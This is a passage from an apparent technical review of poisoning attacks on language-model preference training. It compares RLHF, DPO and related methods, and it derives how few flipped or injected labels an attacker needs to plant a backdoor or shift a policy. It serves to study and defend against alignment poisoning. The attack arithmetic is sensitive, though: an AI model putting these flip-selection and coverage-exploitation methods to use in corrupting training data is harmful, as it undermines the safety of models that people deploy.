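*LLM Hypnosis* makes a similar comparison with user feedback. Hilel and colleagues first poisoned a model through Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then switched to DPO with the same prompts and poisoned outputs, using 2,000 examples with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The effects were comparable, and the planted claims appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. Hilel and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from learning relative preferences and isn't specific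 to one loss. That is plausible for KTO and DPO, but they didn't test a method with a separate reward model.

### Learning the preference without acting on it

DPO can fit nearly all the poisoned labels in its training data while the attack still fails on most new prompts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment with 10% poisoned pairs and one epoch of LoRA training. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which the model preferred the attacker's response from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. On new prompts, however, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen.

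One explanation in the paper is that DPO trains the model to prefer one response to another but doesn't directly make the preferred response likely. Suppose a policy writes the attacker's response one time in a million and the honest response one time in a thousand. Making the honest response a million times rarer would reverse the preference, but the policy would still almost never write the attacker's response. The experiment measured the learned preference on training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts, so some of the gap between them could also be ordinary failure to generalise.

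This resembles the gap in RLHF, where a reward model can give higher scores to harmful answers that the policy never produces. Comparing DPO's 99% on training pairs with a PPO policy's rate of harmful answers would misleadingly make DPO look far more fragile. The fair comparisons are between DPO's implicit reward and the RLHF reward model on the same held-out pairs, and between the two policies' answers to the same new prompts.

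### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment, including the two direct comparisons, seems to have trained RLHF and DPO on the same poisoned data with matched settings, poisoning rates close to the threshold, and equally capable attackers. A better test could use a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It would start both methods, including RLHF's reward model, from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, use the same preference pairs for both, and update the same kinds of weights.

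The researchers should first tune PPO and DPO on clean labels until the two policies are about equally good and equally far from the reference policy in KL divergence. They should freeze those settings before poisoning any labels. Otherwise a method could look robust only because it had learned less from the data. Using the same $\beta$ for both methods would not be enough to match them, because PPO and DPO can end up at different distances from their optimum.

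The most important choice in the experiment is which labels to flip. Each corruption rate needs three datasets: one with random flips, one that flips the pairs a clean DPO model ranks most confidently, and one that flips the pairs a clean reward model ranks most confidently. DPO and RLHF should each be tested on all three. If each method degrades most under the flips chosen for it, the 0.5% figure mainly reflects an attack tailored to DPO. If DPO does worse on all three, the method itself is probably more vulnerable to corrupted labels.

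A stronger informed attack on RLHF would be a useful addition. Yang and colleagues show that flipping a label changes the gradient in the same simple way for DPO with a log-linear policy and for a linear reward model, so researchers could give both attackers the same tool for the preference-learning step. Predicting how the corrupted reward model affects PPO would still be harder, and researchers should report how much computing power each attacker used.

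The comparison should include two versions of PPO, one that reuses the poisoned prompts and one that uses clean prompts from elsewhere. If the backdoor appears only with reused prompts, teams could get much of RLHF's protection just by keeping the PPO prompts separate from those in the preference data.

The full design takes 270 poisoned training runs, covering DPO and two versions of PPO, three ways of choosing flips, six poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, and five random seeds for each combination. A smaller first experiment, with only random flips at 1%, 2% and 5%, would take 45 runs and be enough to show whether the large difference that Sanderson and colleagues found remains when the settings are matched.

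The main measure should be how often the policy complies with new harmful requests, with and without the trigger, across several sampled answers to each. Two hundred prompts with one answer each are too few to rule out a weak backdoor, because even if none of the 200 answers is harmful, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Reporting the whole curve of compliance against poisoning rate would avoid arguments over where the threshold lies.

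Finally, researchers should repeat the comparison without a trigger, flipping labels on only one topic. Most direct evidence on RLHF and DPO concerns backdoors, but many teams use labellers who can't change the prompts. For those teams, the number of flips needed to reverse a preference on one topic matters more than either the 0.5% or the 5% figure.

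## Calculating how many labels an attacker needs

Experiments measure what particular attacks achieve, so they can't rule out an attack that needs fewer labels. Mathematical limits can rule one out, but only for simplified models. Three papers have derived such limits for preference data, one for attackers who add pairs and two for attackers who flip labels. The result for added pairs appears to contradict the experiments, because it suggests that DPO is harder to poison than RLHF.

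### Adding pairs to reach a target policy

In their 2025 paper on data injection, Nika and colleagues ask how many pairs their all-knowing attacker must add to make the trained policy match a target policy on every prompt, within a small tolerance.

The models are simple enough to solve. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights $\omega$, and the policy is log-linear, with weights $\theta$. No response's feature vector is longer than 1, so the difference between two of them is never longer than 2. Each training loss also has a penalty on the weights, with the same constant $\lambda$:

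$$\text{reward model: } \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

This weight penalty is separate from the KL penalty. It keeps the reward model's weights near zero and the DPO policy's weights near those of the reference policy. The DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues introduced has no such term.

The limits come from how little a single pair can do against the weight penalty. Write $v_i$ for the feature difference between the preferred response and the other one in pair $i$, and $m_i = \omega\cdot v_i$ for the reward margin between them. When the reward model has finished training, the pull of the pairs balances the penalty:

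$$\lambda\,\omega = \sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\,v_i, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2 = \sum_i m_i\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

The quantity $m\,\sigma(-m)$ has a maximum of 0.278, at a margin of 1.28. Pairs with small margins barely move the weights towards the target, and pairs with large margins stop moving them once the model has learned those pairs. An attacker training a reward model from scratch therefore needs at least $\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2/0.278$ pairs to reach the weights $\omega^\dagger$ that make the target policy optimal. Nika and colleagues show that this number, rounded up, is also enough.

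Honest pairs already in the dataset usually pull against the attack. With $\bar n$ of them, and $c = 0.278$, the following number of added pairs always suffices for RLHF with a KL penalty:

$$n_{\text{RLHF}} \le \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2\bar n\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{c} \right\rceil.$$

This version applies to a contextual bandit, a setting in which one answer has no effect on the next prompt, as when a chatbot answers single prompts. If the honest data already favour the target, the attacker may need no pairs. Nika and colleagues also give a limit in terms of the KL divergence between the target and the reference policy. The stated limit has a term proportional to $\bar n$, but the last line of its proof has $\bar n^2$, so the simpler limit above is safer to use.

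For DPO the most useful result is a lower limit. Let $\Delta = \lVert\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert$ be the displacement, the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the reference policy, and let $t$ be how far from the target weights training may end. Then

$$n_{\text{DPO}} \ge \frac{\lambda}{c}\,(\Delta - t)^2 - \bar n.$$

The subtraction allows for the attacker's best case, in which every existing pair already helps. There is also an upper limit for DPO, which grows with the size of the dataset and with the distance between the target and the policy that clean data would produce.

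### Why the comparison favours DPO

Nika and colleagues compare the two methods by dividing the lower limit for DPO by the upper limit for RLHF. Their Theorem 6.1 states that an attacker needs at least $\kappa$ times as many added pairs for DPO as for RLHF, where

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{\lambda}{c}(\Delta - t)^2 - \bar n}{\left\lceil \frac{1}{c}\left(\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2\bar n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert\right)\right\rceil}.$$

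Because $\Delta$ is in the numerator, they conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible, relative to RLHF, as the target moves away from the reference policy. This is hard to reconcile with the backdoor experiments, in which DPO generally failed at lower poisoning rates than RLHF. Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to its being a form of supervised learning.

The trouble is that $\omega^\dagger$, in the denominator, depends on the displacement too. The reward that makes the target policy optimal is its implicit reward, $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference policy. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, it follows that

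$$\omega^\dagger = \beta\,(\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert = \beta\Delta.$$

Now suppose there is no existing data. Leaving out the rounding, the ratio becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{(\Delta - t)^2}{\beta^2\Delta^2} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(1 - \frac{t}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The ratio rises with the displacement but levels off at $1/\beta^2$. It rises because the formula allows the attacker on DPO to miss the target by $t$ but requires the attacker on RLHF to hit it exactly. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $t = 0.5$, the ratio is 56 for a displacement of 2, 90 for a displacement of 10, and never more than 100.

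A worked case shows the sizes involved. Take $\beta = 0.1$, a displacement of 2 and no tolerance. A displacement of 2 can multiply the odds between two responses by up to $e^4$, or about 55, so the target differs noticeably from the reference. The target reward weights have length $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The number of pairs, before rounding, is

$$\text{RLHF: } \frac{\lambda \times 0.04}{0.278} = 0.14\,\lambda, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{\lambda \times 4}{0.278} = 14.4\,\lambda.$$

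With $\lambda = 100$, the attacker needs 15 pairs for RLHF and about 1,436 for DPO. These counts are too low, because with reward weights this small, no pair of responses can reach the ideal margin of 1.28. The largest possible margin is 0.4, which raises the counts to 25 and 2,492 but leaves the ratio at 100.

The whole factor comes from the weight penalty. Write the DPO loss in terms of its implicit reward weights, $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$, and it becomes

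$$-\sum_i \log\sigma(\omega\cdot v_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2.$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\lambda/\beta^2$ in place of $\lambda$. Using the same constant for both methods therefore penalises DPO's implicit reward 100 times as heavily at $\beta = 0.1$. With a heavier penalty, any data, honest or corrupted, changes the model less. If a team used $\beta^2\lambda$ for DPO instead, the two losses would be identical, and an attacker would need the same number of pairs for both methods.

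The calculation assumes shared features, exact training and no existing data. Under those assumptions, DPO's advantage in the theorem comes from how the penalty is scaled, and the same comparison at $\beta = 1$ would show no advantage. Because it relies on those assumptions, the calculation doesn't establish that the two methods are equally robust in practice.

### Existing data makes the bound uninformative

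Real attackers add pairs to datasets that already contain honest ones, and the theorem weakens quickly as the number of honest pairs grows. The table shows the results of the theorem's formula for the same case, with $\beta = 0.1$, a displacement of 2, $\lambda = 100$ and no tolerance.

| Honest pairs already in the dataset | Value of $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96 |
| 100 | 8.4 |
| 500 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |
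| 1,500 | negative |

With more than about 580 honest pairs, $\kappa$ is below 1 and the theorem no longer shows that DPO is harder to attack. DPO may still be harder to attack, because $\kappa$ is only a lower bound on the ratio. Above about 1,436 pairs, $\kappa$ is negative, so the theorem's lower bound on the number of pairs the attacker needs is also negative and therefore uninformative.

Nika and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it a mild restriction, because a target policy often differs a lot from the reference. The harmlessness dataset in the backdoor experiments has 42,537 pairs. For a dataset of that size and a displacement of 2, the lower limit for DPO is positive only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 2,960. With $\lambda = 1$, the displacement would have to exceed 109. In ordinary DPO, where $\lambda$ is zero, the limit is never positive.

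The upper limit for RLHF is also far above what attackers need in practice. For target reward weights of length 0.2 and the same 42,537 pairs, the limit is about 61,000 added pairs, more than the dataset contains. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor in an RLHF policy by corrupting about 2,130 pairs in that dataset. Their attacker wanted only to change the answers to triggered prompts, while the theorem's attacker must determine the policy's behaviour on every prompt.

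The theorem also assumes that the second stage of RLHF finds exactly the best policy for the corrupted reward. In experiments, that stage, PPO, gave RLHF the most protection, and in several of them weak corruption did not pass through it to the final policy. The theorem and the experiments don't really conflict, because they concern different attackers, different goals and, in effect, different versions of RLHF.

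### Flipping labels instead of adding pairs

Flipping labels requires a different calculation, which Nika and colleagues leave to future work. In the earlier example with 80 labels for response A and 20 for response B, an attacker can force a tie with 30 flips but would need 60 added labels, because each flip removes an honest label and adds a false one. But an attacker can flip labels only on existing comparisons, so halving a limit on added pairs doesn't give the limit on flips.

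Yang, Xu and Lai describe their 2026 paper as, to their knowledge, the first theoretical analysis of label flips in this setting. But Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, had already derived upper and lower limits on the number of flips. They assume a linear reward with fixed features, and they let the attacker change the probability of each label instead of the label itself. For this analysis, take $v_i$ as the feature difference between the two responses in a fixed order, and $p_i$ as the probability that the label favours the first. The reward model then finishes training where

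$$\sum_i p_i\,v_i = \sum_i \sigma(\omega\cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

The labels appear only in the sum on the left, so any two sets of flips that change this sum by the same amount produce the same reward model, even if they flip different pairs.

Suppose length is the only feature, and an attack flips 100 labels on pairs whose responses differ by one unit of length. If the largest difference in the dataset is five units, 20 flips on pairs with that difference would change the sum by the same amount, provided there are enough such pairs with suitable labels. No attack with the same effect can use fewer than 20 flips. In general, the lower limit depends on the part of the planned label changes that is reflected in the features, and the rest has no effect.

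This waste can be large when a dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features. For example, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B has 4,096 features in its final layer, about a tenth of the number of pairs in the harmlessness dataset. Kusaka and colleagues also found in experiments that an attacker could save the most flips when there were few features relative to pairs. A published poisoning rate may therefore overstate how many labels a careful attacker would need to flip for the same result.

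The limits are idealised because they allow fractional changes to a label's probability, which are possible only if several people label the same pair. With one label per pair, an attacker can only flip the label or leave it unchanged, so the true minimum may be higher than the calculated one.

Kusaka and colleagues apply the same limits to RLHF and DPO because the two methods share an optimal policy. Their analysis uses a loss with no weight penalty, and DPO's apparent advantage disappears without that penalty, which fits the explanation of Theorem 6.1 given above.

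### The fewest flips that could work

Yang and colleagues count whole flips and concentrate on DPO with log-linear policies, where each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. They first calculate the target gradient, $g^\dagger$, which is the gradient of the DPO loss on the clean dataset at the attacker's target policy. If $g^\dagger$ is zero, training on the clean data already ends at the target. Otherwise, the attacker needs flips whose shifts add up to exactly $-g^\dagger$.

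Since two feature vectors differ by at most 2, no flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$. The number of flips, $K$, must therefore satisfy

$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

With a target gradient of length 2 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the attacker must flip at least $2/0.2 = 10$ labels. If the attacker can accept a leftover gradient of length 0.5, the minimum falls to 8. The target gradient is a sum over the whole dataset, so doubling the number of similar pairs roughly doubles the target gradient and the number of flips needed, which makes the limit in effect a minimum share of the labels.

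Ten flips would be enough only if every one of them had the largest possible effect and pushed in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues sharpen the limit by measuring how similar the directions are. Their measure, called coherence, is the largest absolute cosine between the effects of any two flips. It is 0 if all the effects are at right angles and 1 if some pair of effects lies along the same line. If $B$ is the largest effect of a single flip and $\mu$ is the coherence, no attack with $K$ flips can reach the target exactly when

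$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

The table shows what this condition adds in the same example, where the target gradient has length 2 and no flip has an effect larger than 0.2. Yang and colleagues measured the two middle values of coherence on subsets of a real dataset.

| Coherence | Fewest flips that the condition does not rule out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.263 | 19 |
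| 0.807 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 |

An attacker thus benefits from a dataset with many similar comparisons, because their effects add up instead of pulling in different directions. Unfortunately for the defender, a single pair of near-duplicate comparisons is enough to bring the coherence close to 1, and large datasets usually contain some. A second condition avoids this weakness by using the spectral norm of all the flip effects together, which measures how strongly they line up across the dataset as a whole. It rules out every attack with $K$ flips when

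$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert > \sqrt{K}\,\lVert V\rVert_2,$$

where $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the flip effects. Because the right-hand side grows with the square root of $K$, this condition tends to be more useful for large numbers of flips.

A team could calculate both conditions for a log-linear model, but they rule out only one target policy at a time. A dataset that passes for one harmful policy may fail for another that is just as harmful. When some tolerance is allowed, the conditions concern the size of the leftover gradient at the target, so the trained policy could still end up fairly close to the target even though that gradient is larger than the tolerance.

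They also start from clean data, which a team that suspects poisoning doesn't have. But flips are reversible, so the team could run the same calculation on the labels it received. If flipping up to $K$ of those labels couldn't produce a particular policy, then the clean labels wouldn't have produced it either, provided the attacker flipped no more than $K$.

Failing to meet the conditions doesn't prove that an attack exists. The NP-hardness of finding an attack doesn't protect a defender much, because the attacker's particular case may be easy to solve, or an approximate solution may be good enough.

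### A small test on real comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a public collection of comparisons from Reddit. They used 20,000 pairs, converted each response into 768 features with a small frozen language model, and trained a log-linear DPO policy with $\beta = 1$. They then attacked much smaller subsets of the data.

In the main test, the researchers chose 7 of 50 pairs at random and defined the target as the policy those seven flips would produce, so a successful attack was certain to exist. Two search methods each recovered exactly those seven flips in under a second. Retraining on the flipped labels produced a policy 0.224 away from the one trained on clean labels, measured as the sum of absolute changes in probability. If that distance is an average over prompts, as in the paper's theory, the attack moved about 11 percentage points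 of probability from some responses to others.

They also report a distance of only about 0.012 between the policies from the recovered flips and those from the planted ones. This doesn't show that the search found the right labels, because in their tests the distance hardly changed even when the search missed most of the planted flips.

A larger test planted 10 flips among 401 pairs and compared two subsets. The search found more of the planted flips in the subset with a coherence of 0.263 than in the one with 0.807. Similar comparisons therefore make it harder to identify which flips to choose with this kind of search, even though they allow a given number of flips to move the policy further.

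The test also shows that the minimum of $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/2\beta$ can be too high on real features. With $\beta = 1$, no flip should have had an effect larger than 2, but the largest in one subset was 3.47, because the language model's feature vectors were longer than the theory assumes. On real features, a team should divide $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ by the largest effect it measures instead of by $2\beta$. Otherwise the data will look safer than it is.

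None of these experiments targeted a harmful behaviour or generated text. They show that the algebra works on features from real comparisons, but not how many label flips would make a chatbot unsafe.

### How a lower beta changes the number of flips

Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a fixed target gradient. Yet Pathmanathan and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ made DPO easier to backdoor. Both statements can be true, because the target gradient doesn't stay fixed when $\beta$ changes. With $v_i$ again pointing from the other response to the preferred one, the target gradient is

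$$g^\dagger = -\beta\sum_i \sigma\big(-\beta\, v_i\cdot(\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}})\big)\,v_i \;+\; \lambda\,(\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the pull of the clean labels. Like the effect of a flip, it is multiplied by $\beta$, so lowering this factor weakens both in the same proportion. A lower $\beta$ therefore changes the number of flips needed only through the $\beta$ inside the sigmoid, which usually helps the attacker, and through the weight penalty, which hinders the attacker.

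In the two-response example, with 80 honest labels for A and 20 for B, suppose the attacker wants a policy that chooses B 90% of the time. The target log-odds for A are $L = \log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$. Without a penalty on the log-odds, a share $\sigma(\beta L)$ of the labels must favour A, so the attacker must flip $80 - 100\,\sigma(\beta L)$ labels. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ raises this number by $2.2\,\lambda/\beta$.

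| $\beta$ | Effect of one flip | Target gradient without a weight penalty | Flips needed without a weight penalty | Flips needed with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.5 | 55 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 36 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 31 | 53 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 makes each flip ten times weaker but the target gradient about twenty times smaller, so the attacker needs roughly half as many flips. Without a weight penalty, the number of flips needed keeps falling towards 30, where the labels are tied.

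In the last column, a lower $\beta$ does protect the model. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, even a light penalty on the weights matters more than the labels, and the number of flips an attacker needs rises again. The same scaling produced the $1/\beta^2$ in the comparison of RLHF and DPO. Ordinary DPO has no such penalty, so the column without it is the better guide to practice.

The effect of $\beta$ also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who only wants to weaken the preference for A, so that the policy chooses it 60% of the time, needs 20 flips at a $\beta$ of 1 and 29 at 0.1. A lower $\beta$ makes this attack harder because it magnifies any honest majority that remains, so the attacker has to flip labels until they are nearly tied. A backdoor attack leaves no honest majority on triggered prompts, so a lower $\beta$ only helps that attacker.

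## Working out the performance lost to a given share of corrupted labels

A team that suspects poisoning may not know which policy the attacker wanted. It can still ask how much worse its model could be if, say, 5% of the labels are wrong. Several papers prove upper limits on this loss. They measure it by the suboptimality gap,

$$J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\hat\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y),$$

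where $r$ is the true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi^\dagger$ is a policy chosen for comparison, usually the best one. The corrupted share of the labels is $\alpha$.

The gap is an average over ordinary prompts, so it is a poor measure of targeted attacks. If a trigger never appears in ordinary prompts, even a backdoor that always works adds nothing to the gap. If 1% of prompts are about medical doses and the reward on those falls by 3, the gap grows by only 0.03.

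### One regression behind both methods

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, showed that with linear rewards and log-linear policies, RLHF and DPO reduce to the same estimation problem. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$. An honest labeller prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(\omega\cdot v_i)$, so estimating $\omega$ from such labels is logistic regression. The parameter $\omega$ is the reward model's weights in RLHF and $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$ in DPO, where $\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the best policy and the reference policy. Both methods use the same pairs and labels, so a corrupted label affects either one only through the error in $\hat\omega$.

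Their attacker can inspect the dataset and then set the labels of up to $\alpha n$ of the $n$ pairs. Suppose no $v_i$ is longer than 1. Changing one label then moves the average gradient by at most $1/n$, and changing $\alpha n$ labels moves it by at most $\alpha$. How far the weights move in response depends on how sharply the loss curves. The curvature is at least $\gamma\xi$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps and $\xi$ measures how well the pairs cover the least covered direction in feature space. Corruption can therefore move the weights by at most about

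$$\lVert\hat\omega - \omega\rVert \lesssim \frac{\alpha}{\gamma\,\xi}.$$

There is also an ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The corruption term does not shrink with more data.

The factor $1/\gamma$ is about 5 if the largest reward gap is 1, 22 if it is 3, and 150 if it is 5. It grows because, when labellers are nearly unanimous, a small change in their votes looks like a large change in reward.

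For RLHF, the last step uses the fact that no response has a feature vector longer than 1. The estimated reward of any response is therefore off by at most $\lVert\hat\omega-\omega\rVert$. At worst, the estimate is too high by that much for the policy that training picks and too low by the same amount for the best policy, so the performance gap is at most $2\lVert\hat\omega-\omega\rVert$. DPO instead converts $\hat\omega$ into policy weights by dividing by $\beta$ and adding $\theta_{\text{ref}}$.

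If the data barely covers some direction, $\xi$ is close to zero and this limit is useless. Zhou, Wu and Orabona give a second limit for that case. Its corruption term is $\sqrt\alpha/\gamma$ multiplied by a coverage factor, which depends on how well the data covers the comparison policy for a version of RLHF that allows for uncertainty in the reward, and on the worst-covered policy in the whole class for DPO. With the usual scaling of the weights, they consider this the only important difference between the RLHF and DPO limits.

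### How poor coverage magnifies a few bad labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses. In 990 pairs the responses differ only in politeness, and in the other ten only in accuracy. Labellers prefer the more polite or more accurate response by 9 to 1. An attacker flips five labels, or 0.5% of the dataset.

| Where the attacker flips five labels | Labels before | Labels after | Fitted log-odds before | Fitted log-odds after |
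|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 891 to 99 | 886 to 104 | 2.20 | 2.14 |
| Accuracy | 9 to 1 | 4 to 6 | 2.20 | −0.41 |

The same five flips barely change the first preference but reverse the second. Here $\xi$ is 0.01, so $\alpha/\xi$ is 0.5, the share of accuracy labels that the attacker changed.

Coverage of responses matters in the same way. Suppose the reference policy writes response A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%, and a team samples 1,000 pairs from it. About 480 pairs compare A with B, and only about two include C. Suppose both compare C with A and honest labellers prefer A, but an attacker flips the two labels. C then wins every comparison it appears in, and the DPO loss keeps falling as C becomes more likely relative to A. A policy trained to the optimum would therefore almost always write C, even though only 0.2% of the labels are wrong.

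The concentrability coefficient, one measure of coverage, is the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the responses that a policy writes. It is 1.7 for a policy that always writes A and 1,000 for one that always writes C. The limits grow with its square root, so they include a factor of 1.3 if the guarantee needs to cover only the policy that writes A, and 32 if it must cover every policy.

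Plain DPO needs the second kind of guarantee because nothing in its loss discourages the policy from favouring rarely compared responses. Song and colleagues proved that IPO needs it too.

### Pessimism about rare responses

Pessimistic methods assume the worst about responses for which they have little evidence. Zhou, Wu and Orabona analyse a version of RLHF that first finds all the reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well, then rates each policy by its expected reward, relative to a reference policy, under the least favourable of those functions.

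In the example, C won both its comparisons. But if labellers really preferred A by 73% to 27%, C would still win both about 7% of the time. A 95% confidence set would therefore include rewards that put C well below A, and a pessimistic method would avoid C. The set must also be large enough to allow for corruption, and its theoretical size includes the $\sqrt\alpha$ term, so a team using this method has to assume a value for $\alpha$.

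χPO, a variant of DPO that *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduced, gets a similar effect without building a confidence set. It adds a penalty called the χ² divergence to the KL penalty, which changes the implicit reward from $\beta\log\rho$ to

$$\beta\,(\rho + \log\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If corrupted labels make C look better than A and B by a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, DPO multiplies C's probability relative to A and B by about 22,000, so C makes up 96% of the policy's answers. With χPO, the linear term in $\rho$ limits this factor to about nine, and C makes up 0.9% of answers.

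This protection would make χPO slow to adopt C if C really were the best response, and its guarantee relative to a policy that always writes C would be weak. Pessimism also helps little when a common response has many flipped labels, because the data then strongly support the wrong preference.

The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. When preferences can be cyclic, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, coverage of the comparison policy alone is not enough for any method.

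### A bounded loss and a better proof

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, kept the χPO form of the implicit reward but replaced its log loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the first response being preferred, and let $z$ be 1 if the label agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The new loss is simply

$$(p - z)^2.$$

This loss can never exceed 1 because it squares an error in the probability, unlike IPO, which squares an error in the log-ratio. If the model is 99% sure of a preference and the label contradicts it, the log loss is 4.6 and the squared loss is 0.98. At 99.99%, the log loss rises to 9.2 while the squared loss stays just below 1.

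The squared loss also weakens a wrong label's pull on a confident model. At 99% confidence, a wrong label has a gradient weight of 0.99 under the log loss and about 0.02 under the squared loss. But the squared loss weakens the pull of correct labels by the same factor. When one comparison is labelled many times, both losses are smallest where $p$ equals the observed share of labels, so a model trained with the squared loss still learns the wrong preference if an attacker has flipped most of them.

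The original analysis of SquareχPO bounded the corruption term in the average squared error by a multiple of $\alpha$. Weng and colleagues proved that the correct order for the same algorithm is $\alpha^2$, an improvement that Zhou and colleagues had expected. Leaving out constants, the square root of the corruption term at $\alpha = 0.05$ falls from about 0.22 to 0.05.

The better rate depends on Huber corruption, in which chance decides which pairs receive bad labels. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, if each label comes from a bad source with probability $\alpha$, the expected label on any pair shifts by at most $2\alpha$, so the average squared shift across pairs is at most $4\alpha^2$. An attacker who chooses the pairs can shift the expected label by 2 on a share $\alpha$ of them, which gives an average squared shift of $4\alpha$. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the root-mean-square shift is at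 most 0.10 under Huber corruption, but an attacker can raise it to about 0.45.

The improvement therefore doesn't extend to an attacker who picks which labels to flip. Weng and colleagues list stronger, adaptive attackers as an open problem for general models. They also leave open whether the log loss, which ordinary DPO uses, has any such guarantee under Huber corruption, because a single label can increase that loss without limit. The results of Zhou, Wu and Orabona cover both labels picked by an attacker and the log loss, but only for linear models.

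The full limit for SquareχPO without any privacy protection has the form

$$\kappa\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \alpha\right),$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from and $\kappa$ contains the coverage factor. For a log-linear policy with $d$ features, $\log|\Pi|$ is roughly $d$. With 100 features and $\alpha = 0.05$, the two terms are equal at 40,000 pairs. Beyond that, the corruption term is the larger of the two, and more data of the same quality does less and less to lower the limit.

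These limits show how the loss grows, but they are little use for estimating its size. The factor $\kappa$ also includes $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. At $R = 3$, $e^{2R}$ is about 403, so 5% corruption gives a limit of at least 20, although no policy can lose more than 3.

Setting $\beta$ is also harder in practice than in the theorem. Weng and colleagues note that SquareχPO can be run without knowing $\alpha$, but its guarantee assumes a suitable $\beta$. In their proof for a closely related method with the log loss, the suitable $\beta$ is proportional to the estimation error. More corruption therefore calls for a higher $\beta$, but a team that doesn't know $\alpha$ can only guess how much to raise it.

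### Labels randomised for privacy

Randomised response flips each label with probability $1/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. In terms of $\varepsilon$, the scaling that corrects for the flips is

$$c(\varepsilon) = \frac{e^\varepsilon+1}{e^\varepsilon-1}.$$

Corruption before the flips adds $\alpha$ to the limit, and corruption after them adds $c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha$. The table shows the result for 5% corruption.

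| $\varepsilon$ | Labels flipped for privacy | $c(\varepsilon)$ | Corruption first | Corruption after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 4.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In both orders, the sampling error also grows by a factor of $c(\varepsilon)$, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ a team needs about 4.7 times as many labels for the same precision. Weng and colleagues use known lower bounds for simpler problems to show that the extra factor for later corruption is unavoidable.

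Whether corruption comes before or after randomisation depends on where the randomisation happens. If it runs on each labeller's own device, a dishonest labeller can skip it and send any label, which counts as corruption after randomisation. If the company randomises the labels after receiving them, corruption comes first, and dishonest labels are randomised in the same way as honest ones. But the company then sees every true label, so labellers have less privacy.

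Zhou and colleagues also analysed a central form of privacy, in which the company holds the raw data and adds randomness when it selects the policy. In this setting, the performance losses from privacy and corruption add together. Their algorithm has to sample from the whole set of possible policies, so they present it as a theoretical benchmark, not a practical method.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona tested the effect of the order by training GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic preference pairs about financial decisions. They used rDPO, which corrects for a known flip rate. rDPO did better when the corruption came first, and the difference grew as $\varepsilon$ fell. They corrupted a random subset of labels, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker who chose which labels to corrupt could do.

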